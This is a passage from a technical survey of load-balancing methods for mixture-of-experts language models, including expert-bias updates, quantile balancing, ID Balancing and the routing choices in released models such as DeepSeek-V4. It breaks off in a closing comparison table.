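The bias can therefore send a token to a different expert without inflating that expert's output. No gradient reaches the bias. After each batch, a separate rule updates it:

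$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+u\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\overline{\text{Load}}-\text{Load}_i\big)$$

The update subtracts u from the bias of each expert with above-average load and adds u to the bias of each expert with below-average load. The step is the same size whether the load is off by one token or a million.

We can run this on the toy case with the raw scores, assuming that the same four tokens arrive in every batch and their scores don't change.

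| Batch | Biases of A and B, step 0.4 | Loads | Biases of A and B, step 2 | Loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 and 0.4 | 3 and 1 | −2 and 2 | 0 and 4 |
| 3 | −0.8 and 0.8 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

A's price relative to B's is the difference between their biases. With a step of 0.4, it rises from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1.6. Prices between 1 and 2 balance the load, so the errors are now zero and the biases stop changing. With a step of 2, the price jumps from 0 to 4. Even t2, whose score for A is 3 points higher than its score for B, moves to B. The next update returns the price to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Each expert gets exactly half the tokens over any two consecutive batches, so MaxVio is 0 over the pair, even though it is 1 in each batch.

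Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in real training. A step of 0.0001 left the load uneven for too long at the start, a step of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later, and 0.001 worked best. With that step, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a three-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. MaxVio over the validation set was 0.04 for both models, compared with 0.72 for the smaller and 0.52 for the larger when trained with the penalty. Perplexity was also slightly lower than with the penalty, at 9.50 instead of 9.56 for the smaller model and 7.92 instead of 7.97 for the larger.

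The gain in balance is large, but the gain in perplexity is small and has more than one possible cause. The paper attributes the perplexity gain to removing the penalty's gradient, which interferes with learning to predict text. But it defines the penalty over a single sequence, so the baseline also had to spread each text evenly over the experts. Qiu and colleagues later improved results by counting the load over a more varied batch, which suggests that some of the perplexity gain may have come from no longer requiring an even spread within each text.

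They also tried a step proportional to the load error. This lowered MaxVio from 0.044 to 0.028–0.040, depending on the step size, but raised perplexity from 9.50 to 9.51–9.53, so they kept the fixed step. Multiplying the scores by a bias instead of adding one gave a perplexity of 9.52–9.54. These differences are too small to be strong evidence for any variant, and the proportional step later mattered in models with many more experts.

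The bias method replaced the penalty's coefficient with a step size, which also needs tuning. In *MoE World Tour*, a series of blog posts in Chinese, Su (2026) points out that a step of 0.001 suits scores between 0 and 1 and that a different scoring function needs a different step. Even with a sigmoid, the scores in some layers are distributed so unusually that no constant step works well. According to Su, the first few layers are often so hard to balance that designers leave them without experts. Arcee's 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large changes the step itself, using what the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) calls "Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates".

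### The dual of the balanced assignment problem

The bias rule looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the balanced assignment problem. Let $z_{ti}$ take any value from 0 to 1, and attach a multiplier $a_t$ to each token's constraint and a price $p_i$ to each expert's, as in the derivation of Sinkhorn routing:

$$\sum_{t,i}z_{ti}h_i(x_t)-\sum_t a_t\Big(\sum_i z_{ti}-k\Big)-\sum_i p_i\Big(\sum_t z_{ti}-\frac{kT}{E}\Big)$$

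Collecting the terms that contain $z_{ti}$ gives

$$\sum_{t,i}z_{ti}\big(h_i(x_t)-a_t-p_i\big)+k\sum_t a_t+\frac{kT}{E}\sum_i p_i$$

For given multipliers, the best choice is $z_{ti}=1$ wherever the bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. This leaves a function of the multipliers alone, called the dual:

$$D(a,p)=\sum_{t,i}\max\big(0,\;h_i(x_t)-a_t-p_i\big)+k\sum_t a_t+\frac{kT}{E}\sum_i p_i$$

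D can never be lower than the total score of a balanced assignment, because a balanced assignment makes both constraint terms zero and is one of the choices of z included in the maximisation. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lowest value of D equals the highest total score of any balanced assignment. Allowing fractional assignments does not change this highest total, because some best solution always consists of zeros and ones.

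For fixed prices, the best $a_t$ lies between the k-th and the next highest of token t's price-adjusted scores. Substituting it gives a function of the prices only:

$$\Phi(p)=\sum_t\Big(\text{sum of the }k\text{ highest values of }h_i(x_t)-p_i\Big)+\frac{kT}{E}\sum_i p_i$$

In the toy case with B's price at zero, Φ is 14 when A's price is 0, 13 at 0.5, 12.5 anywhere from 1 to 2, and 13.5 at 3. The minimum, 12.5, is the total score of the balanced assignment, and prices from 1 to 2 produce that assignment. The price usually isn't unique, although the balanced assignment is unless several tie for the highest total score.

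Now raise expert i's price by a tiny amount. The first part of Φ falls by that amount for every token that uses the expert, and the second part rises by kT/E times the amount. Away from ties, the slope is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial p_i}=\frac{kT}{E}-\text{Load}_i$$

Φ has a negative slope in the price of an overloaded expert, so raising that price lowers Φ. The fixed-step rule raises it by lowering the expert's bias. The rule is gradient descent on Φ that uses only the sign of the slope.

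The auction in BASE uses token prices, which estimate the other set of multipliers, $a_t$. These imply a price for each expert, which is the cut-off between the tokens it takes and the ones it leaves. After the first round in the toy case, the token prices were 3, 1, 1.5 and 0. Subtracting them from A's scores leaves 2, 3, 1.5 and 2, so A's cut-off for two tokens is 2. Subtracting them from B's scores leaves 1, 0, 1 and 0, so B's cut-off is between 0 and 1. A's price therefore exceeds B's by between 1 and 2, as before.

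Sinkhorn routing minimises a smoothed version of Φ. With k = 1, the entropy term replaces each token's highest adjusted score with a soft maximum:

$$\Phi_\tau(p)=\tau\sum_t\log\sum_i e^{(h_i(x_t)-p_i)/\tau}+\frac{T}{E}\sum_i p_i$$

The slope for each expert is now T/E minus the expert's total share in the table, so the slopes are all zero exactly when every column has its target sum. In the toy case at τ = 1, setting the slopes to zero gives the price difference of 1.61 found earlier. As τ approaches zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and $\Phi_\tau$ becomes Φ.

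So the auction, Sinkhorn's scaling factors and the expert biases all estimate the same prices. The auction and Sinkhorn compute prices from scratch for each batch, iterate until they nearly converge, and discard them after routing the batch. The bias method adjusts its prices by one small step per batch and keeps the result. Prices computed from the current batch can balance it (apart from rounding, in Sinkhorn's case), but they make the routing non-causal. Stored prices keep the routing causal, but they come from other text and so may not balance the current batch.

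Since Φ is convex, following its slope with steps that shrink at a suitable rate would reach the minimum if the scores stayed the same. But the scores change during training, because every update alters the model and every batch contains different text. A fixed step keeps following the minimum as it moves but never quite settles. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) analyses the bias method as an operational problem of keeping as few experts idle as possible, and Su lists it among the papers that treat balancing as an allocation problem.

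Chen, Li and colleagues, in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, object that most methods react to noisy counts from single batches, when the aim is to use the experts evenly over all the training text. A router that sends each token to expert A or B with equal probability is balanced on average, but it splits a batch of four tokens two and two only 37.5% of the time. A rule that reacts to every uneven batch would keep correcting this router even though it is already balanced.

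They instead minimise a function φ of the expected routing distribution. φ must be strictly convex and symmetric across experts, so its minimum is at equal shares. One example is the sum of the squared shares. Convex duality turns this into a problem with both a minimisation and a maximisation, which they solve during training with mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that can suit quantities such as probabilities better than simply subtracting the gradient.

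### Binary integer programming and quantile balancing

Fixed steps are slow to correct prices that are far from their correct values. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* criticised both the penalty and the bias method for leaving the load very uneven in the first training steps and improving it only slowly. It instead recomputes the prices in every batch by approximately solving the assignment problem. Su describes this algorithm as an earlier version of quantile balancing, which he published in February 2026.

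Quantile balancing minimises D by alternating between two steps, each with an exact answer. First, hold the expert prices fixed. Raising $a_t$ increases the term $k\,a_t$ at a rate of k, and it reduces the first sum at a rate equal to the number of experts whose adjusted score is still above $a_t$. The two cancel when exactly k experts are above it. Then hold the $a_t$ fixed. By the same argument, the best $p_i$ is one that exactly kT/E tokens clear. Where a whole interval would do, Su takes its lower end:

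$$a_t\leftarrow(k+1)\text{-th highest of }h_i(x_t)-p_i\text{ over the experts}$$

$$p_i\leftarrow\Big(\tfrac{kT}{E}+1\Big)\text{-th highest of }h_i(x_t)-a_t\text{ over the tokens}$$

In both lines, a fraction k/E of the values lies above the cut-off. The cut-off is therefore the 1 − k/E quantile, which gives the method its name. The method needs no step size, and it works for scores on any scale because the prices are in the same units as the scores.

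In the toy case, both prices start at zero. With k = 1, $a_t$ is each token's second-highest score, so the values are 4, 1, 2.5 and 0. Subtracting them from A's scores leaves 1, 3, 0.5 and 2. The third-highest of these is 1, so A's price can be 1 or, equally well, any value up to 2. Subtracting them from B's scores leaves four zeros, so B's price stays at zero. A price of exactly 1 for A leaves t1 tied between the experts, but the midpoint of 1.5 gives the balanced assignment. This takes one update, whereas the fixed-step rule needed two updates and a well-chosen step.

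With more than two experts, balancing is harder because all the prices change at once, and each new price is right only for the old values of $a_t$. Neitemeier and colleagues note that a single round doesn't in general solve the whole problem. In practice, Su still runs only one round per batch, starting from the stored prices, to save computation and avoid fitting the prices too closely to one batch.

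The layer must route the current batch with the old prices before updating them, because the new prices depend on later tokens and could leak information about them. Su accepts that the leak would be very small, but warns that large models can exploit tiny flaws. By the limit that Sun and colleagues derived for expert choice, 256 prices of 32 bits each could leak at most 8,192 bits per layer, or less than 0.01 bits per token in a batch of a million. Su also argues that a model should route the same way in training as in use, a reason that applies however small the leak is.

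Su says that the binary-integer-programming method gets this order wrong, because it updates the prices before picking the experts. It also sets upper limits, giving each token at most k experts and each expert at most kT/E tokens, where quantile balancing requires exact equality. With upper limits, prices can't be negative, so the algorithm replaces every negative result with zero. But an underused expert needs a negative price to attract tokens. Without one, it stays underused until all the other prices have risen. In Su's tests, this slowed balancing considerably. The truncated rule limited the load on busy experts but often failed to bring enough tokens to idle ones.

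He reports that quantile balancing works quickly even in the first expert layer, where the fixed step does poorly. Quantile balancing usually has no clear advantage in layers that the fixed step can already balance.

The price update takes more computation than counting tokens. To find each expert's exact cut-off, the layer must pick out one value from millions spread over many devices. Su suggests computing the prices separately for parts of the batch and averaging them. He also proposes a hybrid that needs less computation. It keeps the $a_t$ but moves each price by a fixed step along the slope of D, and he places its performance between that of the fixed-step rule and that of quantile balancing. It's hard to see why the hybrid would perform differently from the fixed-step rule. If the $a_t$ come from the same stored prices, the tokens that clear expert i's cut-off are exactly the ones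 the layer has sent to it. The slope is then the load error, and the update is the same as Wang and colleagues' rule.

The next post in *MoE World Tour* drops the requirement that every token gets k experts. The $a_t$ then disappear, and a single quantile of each expert's scores gives its exact price, with no alternation. These prices are the cut-offs of expert choice, and Sun and colleagues use a stored version of them in Expert Threshold routing.

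Other teams soon adopted quantile balancing, including the developers of Kimi K3. In April 2026, Larry Dial of OpenAthena published a test of the method on a model with 32 billion parameters, five billion of them active per token, trained with about $10^{22}$ operations. The title describes the method as validated at that scale. According to Neitemeier and colleagues, the test used prices averaged over devices, so it tested an approximation of quantile balancing.

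### ID Balancing and the size of the correction

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ID Balancing*, compare these rules with PID controllers, which engineers use to hold a temperature or speed at a set value. A PID controller combines a proportional term, which responds to the current error, an integral term, which adds up past errors, and a derivative term, which responds to changes in the error. The fixed-step bias is an integral controller that ignores the size of the error, because it adds up only the signs of past errors. Jin and colleagues classify quantile balancing as a generalised proportional controller, because it sets each price from the latest batch without adding up earlier errors.

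Their own rule uses the integral and derivative terms. It measures each expert's error relative to the average load, $r_i=1-\text{Load}_i/\overline{\text{Load}}$, and updates the bias by

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+\kappa\,r_i+\delta\,g_i\,(r_i-r_i')$$

where $r_i'$ is the expert's error in the previous batch. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if an existing error is growing and 0 otherwise, so the last term acts only when the imbalance is getting worse. The constants κ and δ are both 0.006. After each update, the rule subtracts the average bias from all the biases, which doesn't change any expert's rank.

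The main test used models with 18.9 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, trained on 120 billion tokens. With so many experts, a small change in the scores can shift a large part of an expert's load. The results with three experts per token were:

| Method | Final loss | MaxVio, average over training | MaxVio, worst layer and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing penalty | 1.7527 | 1.72 | 70.8 |
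| Fixed-step bias | 1.7426 | 1.94 | 211.2 |
| Quantile balancing | 1.7432 | 0.80 | 31.1 |
| ID Balancing | 1.7426 | 0.79 | 15.3 |

An expert that processes every token would have 256 times the average load here, so a MaxVio of 211 means that about 83% of tokens had the same expert among their three. With a fixed step of 0.001 and scores between 0 and 1, pushing a popular expert down the ranking can take hundreds of batches. ID Balancing would lower the overloaded expert's bias by about 1.27 in one update, more than the whole range of the scores.

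Even so, the fixed-step model ended with the same loss as ID Balancing. The losses of the three bias-based methods never differed by more than 0.0023, whether each token had three, five or ten experts. In larger models trained on 560 billion tokens, their average scores on nine benchmarks were within a point of each other. The spikes added time on the busiest device and could exhaust its memory, but they did not visibly harm what these models learned.

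Other methods sometimes balance the load more evenly than ID Balancing. With five or ten experts per token, quantile balancing had a lower average MaxVio than ID Balancing (0.48 against 0.51 with ten). In a stress test with a constant learning rate 2.3 times the usual peak, the worst MaxVio was 3.0 for quantile balancing, 12.0 for ID Balancing and 72.5 for the fixed step. In an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead, the worst MaxVio under ID Balancing was 33.4 with three experts per token, about twice that of the fixed step.

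The comparison somewhat favours ID Balancing, because Jin and colleagues chose its constants after tests on this kind of model but took the fixed step of 0.001 from DeepSeek-V3. In their ablation, the derivative term contributes little. Without it, the average MaxVio was 0.80 instead of 0.79, and the worst value was 15.0 instead of 15.3. Nearly all of the improvement over the fixed step comes from making the step proportional to the error, which Wang and colleagues tried and set aside. LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, uses a rule that Jin and colleagues show to be equivalent to this variant when every expert is an ordinary network.

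Late in training, quantile balancing has the opposite problem. Its prices follow the latest batch closely, so they keep moving when they could settle. Jin and colleagues tried averaging each new price with the old ones. This made the prices steadier but also more out of date, which slowed the correction of large errors early in training.

### What a stored price leaves unbalanced

Neitemeier and colleagues at Aleph Alpha measured how much imbalance remains under quantile balancing. They distinguish global balance, counted over all tokens in a training step, from local balance, counted over the micro-batch that a group of devices processes at one time. Global balance determines whether every expert gets enough tokens to learn from, while local balance determines how long the devices wait for each other.

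They first removed an error in the prices that came from averaging quantiles across devices, since this average can differ from the quantile of the whole batch. Suppose expert A should keep three of six tokens. One device holds tokens whose scores favor A by 0, 0 and 10 points, and another holds tokens whose scores favor it by 4, 5 and 6. The medians are 0 and 5, so the averaged price is 2.5 and A keeps four tokens. A price between 4 and 5 would keep three.

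Exact Quantile Balancing finds the right cut-off without gathering all the scores on one device. The method stores each token's margin for an expert in 16 bits. In the first pass, each device counts the margins in each of the 256 ranges defined by the first eight bits. The counts, summed across devices, show which range contains the cut-off. A second pass does the same with the last eight bits of the margins in that range. With 256 experts, the devices exchange half a mebibyte per layer, regardless of the number of tokens in the batch.

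The test model had 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, routed each token to six of them, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives MaxVio for the worst layer, averaged over the last 1,000 steps. The last column gives the average error on six benchmarks, in bits per byte.

| Method | Global MaxVio | Local MaxVio | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile balancing, averaged over devices | 0.92 | 5.96 | 0.678 |
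| Exact Quantile Balancing | 0.74 | 5.38 | 0.657 |
| Exact, plus a bounded local penalty | 0.74 | 4.30 | 0.676 |
| Exact, plus bounded Load-Error Injection | 0.60 | 3.52 | 0.672 |

Exact quantiles reduced global MaxVio from 0.92 to 0.74 and local MaxVio from 5.96 to 5.38. In the worst layer, the busiest expert still processed 1.74 times its share over a whole step and 6.38 times its share in a micro-batch.

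Chance can't explain so much global imbalance. A step contains about 9.4 million tokens, so each expert should receive about 221,000, and if tokens were independent, random variation would produce a MaxVio of less than 0.01. One likely cause is that the layer applies prices fitted to one batch to the next, which contains different text and which the model processes with updated weights. Another is that one round of quantile balancing doesn't fully solve the assignment problem. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so 0.74 is only an upper limit on the imbalance caused by stale prices in that layer. Both versions in the comparison use prices from the previous batch, so the improvement from 0.92 to 0.74 measures the benefit of exact quantiles.

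Local imbalance has a different cause. Every micro-batch in a step uses the same prices, so fresher prices for the whole batch wouldn't remove it. If one micro-batch contains mostly code and another mostly German, the experts that handle code are overloaded in the first and idle in the second, and the two average out in the global count. Wang and colleagues had seen a milder form of this. Under their method, the load was more even when counted over more tokens at a time, and it approached the global figure. They took this as an advantage for very large models, which process more tokens at once because they spread their experts over more devices. The local measurements of Neitemeier and colleagues show how far a micro-batch can be from the global figure.

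Load-Error Injection brings back a gradient to improve local balance. It adds each expert's local load error directly to the gradient of that expert's scores, for every token in the micro-batch, so training lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underloaded ones. The standard penalty also scales the correction by the router's probabilities and mixes in the errors of other experts. Both versions made the attention layers unstable when the added gradient had no bound.

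The bounded version brought local MaxVio down to 3.52, but the model predicted the benchmark texts slightly worse than with exact quantiles alone. In runs of 500 billion tokens, the strongest injection reduced local MaxVio from 5.14 to 3.54 and average accuracy from 48.25% to 48.00%. The weakest raised accuracy to 50.53% for no obvious reason, but local MaxVio was still 4.68 and global MaxVio was more than twice as high as without injection. With one model size and one random seed, some of these differences are probably noise, including part of the gain in bits per byte from exact quantiles. On three of seven German benchmarks, exact quantiles did very slightly worse than averaged ones.

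Prices can also adapt within a text if they depend only on the tokens so far. Chang (2026) turned to this idea in *Causal Routing Bias for Aux-Loss-Free MoE Training* after quantile balancing didn't work well enough in his small experiments, though he suspected bugs in his own code. One of his versions updates the bias after every token, according to the experts it used. This keeps the routing causal, but each token has to wait for the one before it, which makes training on long texts slow.

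Su's own sequence-level version appeared in May 2026, in a post listed in Backlist's *@Jianlin_S* (2026). It keeps a histogram of each expert's recent scores, giving older tokens less weight, and uses it to set a cut-off at every position in the text. The histogram depends only on the scores, not on which experts earlier tokens used, so the layer can compute all the positions in parallel. In a model with three billion parameters, subtracting the full cut-off from the scores made the load almost perfectly even but raised the training loss by 0.06. Subtracting about 30% of it still improved the balance and left the loss nearly unchanged. A text on a single subject seems to need some experts more than others, and Su leaves open how much balance a model needs within a sequence.

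## Direct comparisons and released models (2024–2026)

Most comparisons so far come from teams proposing one of the methods, and these teams sometimes measured the load over fewer tokens for the baselines than for their own method. Without proposing a new method, *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) compares four existing ones: the balancing penalty, exact balanced assignment with the BASE auction, Sinkhorn routing and the fixed-step expert bias. It also varies the scope, which is the number of text sequences over which a method balances the load.

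### A test with a known answer

In ordinary text, nobody knows which expert each token should go to, so it's hard to tell whether a router has specialised its experts well. Falke and colleagues therefore built training data that can obviously be divided by language. It contains equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The model has 32 experts and uses four per token, so each language can have four experts to itself.

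Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, appear in every language. To separate these from language-specific tokens, Falke and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the language of a single token without its context, and it was right 79% of the time. They counted as language-specific the tokens it classified correctly with the most confidence, roughly half of the total. Their reference router sends these tokens to the four experts for their language and learns where to send the rest. It reached a lower loss than any fully learned router in the test, but routing every token by language did worse than learned routing.

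Besides the loss on held-out text, they used two measures:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\max_{d}\frac{n_i^d}{n_i},\qquad \text{utilisation}=\sum_{i=1}^{E}\min\Big(f_i,\frac{1}{E}\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of language-specific tokens that expert i receives, $n_i^d$ is how many of them are in language d, and $f_i$ is the expert's share of the total load. Purity is 1 if every expert serves a single language and 1/8 if every expert gets an even mixture. Utilisation is 1 minus the part of the load that exceeds the experts' even shares. It is 0.5 in the toy case, where expert A receives the entire load.

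Utilisation can be high even when one expert is heavily overloaded. With 128 experts, a utilisation of 0.96 is compatible with a MaxVio from 0.04 to about 5, depending on whether the excess is spread over many experts or falls on one. Falke and colleagues also compute utilisation over the whole batch, so it measures global rather than local balance.

The test models had one expert layer and 270 million parameters, with 50 million active per token. They were trained on about 10.5 billion tokens, in batches of 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and each sequence was in a single language. The methods balanced over 1, 2, 8, 16 or all 64 sequences, except for the expert bias, which always used all 64. Together with different strengths of the penalty and the bias, these settings gave 98 configurations.

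### Scope mattered more than method

When the penalty covered one sequence at a time, every gain in utilisation reduced purity. Each sequence contains only one language, so balancing it means spreading that language over all 32 experts. Applying the penalty across more sequences made this trade-off less severe. If the sequences are drawn at random, eight of them contain about five of the eight languages on average, and 64 almost always contain all eight.

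Exact assignment had the highest utilisation, as expected. Sinkhorn routing and the expert bias came close to the penalty at its best strength. Falke and colleagues don't rank the four methods by loss, but they conclude that the choice of method matters little compared with scope, and that all four work well once the scope is large enough. This makes it more likely that the small perplexity gain Wang and colleagues reported for the expert bias came from comparing it with a penalty applied to single sequences.

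The penalty was easier to adjust than the bias, because changing the penalty's weight moved the model gradually between even loads and specialised experts. The bias method's step size made no difference to the balance within a certain range, and outside that range the method soon stopped working.

The test favours even loads because all eight languages are the same size, so the ideal router is also balanced. It therefore can't measure how much exact assignment hurts when the right split is uneven, as in Kool and colleagues' toy problem. Falke and colleagues also tried seven languages with 32 experts and eight languages with 40 experts, and found the same pattern, but the languages were still equal in size.

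Their larger-scale check also covers only part of the claim. They trained 9.6-billion-parameter models on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, with the penalty as the only balancing method. Utilisation was about 0.96 at every scope, yet the loss fell as the scope grew from 4 to 16 to 64 sequences, most on specialised material such as mathematics. This is good evidence that scope matters in larger models, but it doesn't show that the four methods remain equally good there.

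Comparing small models on ordinary text may not reveal differences between the methods. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma3, a public training mixture, the rank correlation between the loss and a combined measure of purity and utilisation was −0.28, compared with −0.80 on the eight languages. A tie between two methods in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

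A limit on expert load could reverse the advice about scope. The runs described above had no such limit. When Falke and colleagues added one and dropped the tokens that exceeded it, the models with the lowest losses were those with strong balancing over a small scope, because only they avoided dropping many tokens. The harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialised experts. Balancing over a large scope therefore helps only if the hardware can handle uneven local loads.

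Balanced loads also seemed to matter less with more experts. When Falke and colleagues split each expert into two or four smaller ones and used proportionally more of them per token, the model with the lowest loss had lower utilisation than before the split.

### Penalties and biases together

Many teams combine a penalty with expert biases. Li and colleagues tested two penalty weights, 0.01 and 0.0001, each with biases either off or adjusted in steps of 0.001. With up to 128 experts, no combination was clearly best. With more experts, the biases made the loss worse, and they suspect that the step was too coarse.

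A rough calculation supports them if the biases act on softmax probabilities. With 512 experts, these probabilities average about 0.002, so a single step of 0.001 is half the average. The 0.001 step comes from DeepSeek-V3, which uses sigmoid scores that don't shrink as the number of experts grows.

The number of experts alone can't explain the harm. Jin and colleagues used the same step with 768 experts, and their model with biases still had a lower loss than the one with the penalty. The two studies also differed in training length. Jin and colleagues trained on 120 billion tokens, while Li and colleagues used about 20 tokens per active parameter, or roughly one billion for a model with 50 million active parameters. A fixed-step bias corrects slowly, so its corrections take up a larger part of a short run.

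The paper is inconsistent about which combination was worst. In the discussion it is the weak penalty without biases, but in the caption to the 50M models' results it is the strong penalty with biases. The effects were small below 512 experts. Every run had at least a weak penalty, so the experiment tests whether biases add anything to a penalty, not whether they can replace it.

### Expert choice: why the results conflict

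Expert choice clearly beat token choice in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues and, with large pools, in those of Sun and colleagues. But in the comparison for OLMoE, an open language model from 2024, token choice did better for the same number of training tokens. The developers kept token choice, although expert choice ran about 20% faster.

Pool size could explain this. The OLMoE paper describes each expert as picking tokens from one incoming sequence, which in OLMoE is 4,096 tokens long. Sun and colleagues later found that expert choice did worse than token choice with a pool of 2,000 tokens and better with 8,000, so OLMoE's pool was in the range where the ranking changes. Zhou and colleagues also compared expert choice with token-choice baselines that overflowed heavily, whereas OLMoE's token-choice version avoids overflow by never dropping tokens.

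*HME-PFD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from advertising. It studies a model at Meta that predicts whether a person who clicks on an ad will buy or install something. The model learns partly by imitating a "teacher" model, which also receives information available only after the click, such as how long the person stayed on the advertiser's page. The experts, whose router uses this after-click information, serve only the imitation task, so Meta can discard them before deploying the model.

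Xu and colleagues measured the model's prediction error relative to the error from always predicting the average rate. They compared the results with those of a plain model that had no imitation task and no experts. With two to four experts and learned top-1 routing, the error on the larger dataset ranged from 0.09% below the plain model's to 0.49% above it. With expert choice, it was 1.81% to 2.08% above the plain model's in all twelve versions.

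Examples left without an expert are an obvious possible cause, but they can't be the main one in the versions with two experts. Capacity averaged one expert per example, so random picks would leave 25% to 32% of the examples with none. But Xu and colleagues pass the scores through a softmax, so when there are only two experts, their choices don't overlap (apart from ties) and every example gets an expert. These versions still did no better than the others.

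The equal split itself may have caused the harm. Many examples lack the after-click information, and Xu and colleagues describe a feature present in only 20% of examples. A rule based on availability would send 80% of the examples to one expert and 20% to the other. Expert choice has to send half to each, so it must choose almost arbitrarily among examples with the same missing values and therefore the same scores. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

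HME-PFD gives reason for caution about using expert choice with unequal groups, but it provides little evidence on how built-in balance compares with penalties. Xu and colleagues describe no version with a penalty, and their layer has far fewer experts than a language model's and a much smaller role in the final prediction.

### Hash routing outside language

In *BRANCH-MoE*, Fu, Javanmard and colleagues (2026) propose a tree-shaped router for tabular data, and their baselines include three methods covered here. The model has a single layer of 16 experts, four of which process each row. The datasets cover ad clicks (Criteo), forest types (Covertype), particle collisions (HIGGS) and song release years (YearPredictionMSD). Each cell gives the held-out loss, averaged over five seeds, followed by the standard deviation of expert load divided by its mean.

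| Method | Ad clicks | Forest types | Particle collisions | Release years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing penalty | 0.4462 / 0.003 | 0.2406 / 0.141 | 0.5276 / 0.104 | 0.6766 / 0.278 |
| Expert bias | 0.4461 / 0.004 | 0.2421 / 0.001 | 0.5264 / 0.002 | 0.6746 / 0.003 |
| Hash table | 0.4471 / 0.002 | 0.4465 / 0.003 | 0.5574 / 0.002 | 0.6899 / 0.004 |

The expert bias balanced the load far better than the penalty on three of the four datasets, with about the same loss. Hash routing balanced the load as well as the bias did, but it had the highest loss of any expert model on every dataset, almost twice as high on forest types. An even load doesn't ensure a low loss if the assignment ignores what the rows have in common.

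This result differs from that of Roller and colleagues, whose hash layers beat Switch on text, probably because the inputs to the hash are different. A word's identity is a good guide to how to process it, but a row of measurements has no comparable identity, and a hash can send two nearly identical plots of forest to unrelated experts.

Fu and colleagues chose each learned router's best scoring function on the same held-out data they report, which makes the learned routers look slightly better, but the gap on forest types is much too large for this to matter. On forest types, the scoring function mattered more than the choice between learned routers. Replacing a linear function with a small neural network lowered the loss by 0.017 to 0.028, while the losses of the learned routers using that network differed by at most 0.0049. On ad clicks, the same change caused the penalty-based router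 to drop about 68% of its assignments.

### What large released models use

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models that combine three balancing methods. The Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters and sends each token to 6 of 384 routed experts. The Flash model has 284 billion parameters and uses 6 of 256 routed experts. Each layer also has one shared expert.

Most layers use expert biases adjusted in fixed steps of 0.001. A penalty with a weight of only 0.0001 applies to each sequence separately, to prevent extreme imbalance within it. The first three expert layers use hash routing, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary feed-forward networks in its first few layers.

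The biases respond to the load over a whole training batch, which reached 94.4 million tokens for Pro, so they do little to balance the load within one unusual text. The per-sequence penalty covers that case, and its small weight should limit the harm that Falke and colleagues found when a penalty spreads one kind of text over every expert.

The hash table may suit the first layers because learned routing helps less there. Su says early layers are often hard to balance. Falke and colleagues trained an eight-layer model, and the experts in its first expert layer specialised only weakly under every configuration. At that depth, a token's vector contains little context, so a router has little to use beyond the token's identity.

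The table still overloads the experts that handle very common words, and a bias can't correct this, because the table ignores scores.

DeepSeek also replaced the sigmoid with the square root of a softplus, $\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{h})}$, which has no upper limit. It kept the bias update step at 0.001, although Su had warned that this value suits scores between 0 and 1. The scores may stay in a similar range in practice, or the step size may matter less in a long run. Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which allows at least 350,000 bias updates.

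Balancing the load did not make training stable. DeepSeek reports repeated jumps in the loss, which coincided with extreme values in the expert layers that routing seemed to make worse. One of its two remedies was to choose the experts with an older copy of the model's parameters while computing everything else with the current ones. This takes about 20% more time, so the training system turns it on only after a jump and later returns to normal routing. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why this works.

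Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses quantile balancing and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. Slow price corrections are risky with that many experts, as seen in Jin and colleagues' tests, where loads became extreme under the fixed step.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes two mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 375 billion parameters and uses 8 of 192 routed experts per token, and the smaller has 36 billion and uses 8 of 100. Both keep ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three layers, where DeepSeek-V4 uses its hash tables. The smaller model also routes inside attention, picking 4 of 64 small "value experts" for each token, which creates a second load to balance. The team has published training logs and dozens of checkpoints for each model, which should let outsiders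 follow the load of every expert throughout training.

A method's use in released models shows that it is practical at full scale. Expert biases and stored prices take little compute to update and, unlike exact assignment and expert choice, keep the routing causal.

A balancing method's adoption doesn't show that it gives the best model. Testing that would require repeating a training run of trillions of tokens with only the balancing changed. DeepSeek-V4 also differs from DeepSeek-V3 in its attention design, residual connections and optimiser, so nobody can tell from its benchmark scores how much the balancing contributed. Teams also have good reason to keep a method that worked in their last model, even if another might be slightly better.

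### Where the imbalance goes

The load is uneven because the router scores some experts higher than others for the text at hand, and none of these methods removes that cause. Making the load more even than the scores alone would make it means that some tokens do not get an expert they scored highly with, while leaving those tokens alone gives some device more work. The methods differ in which of these drawbacks they have. The last column shows how each method routes the four tokens of the toy case, all of which score higher with A.

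| Method | Where the imbalance goes | In the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a capacity limit | Dropped tokens | A is full after t1 and t2, and the layer drops t3 and t4 |
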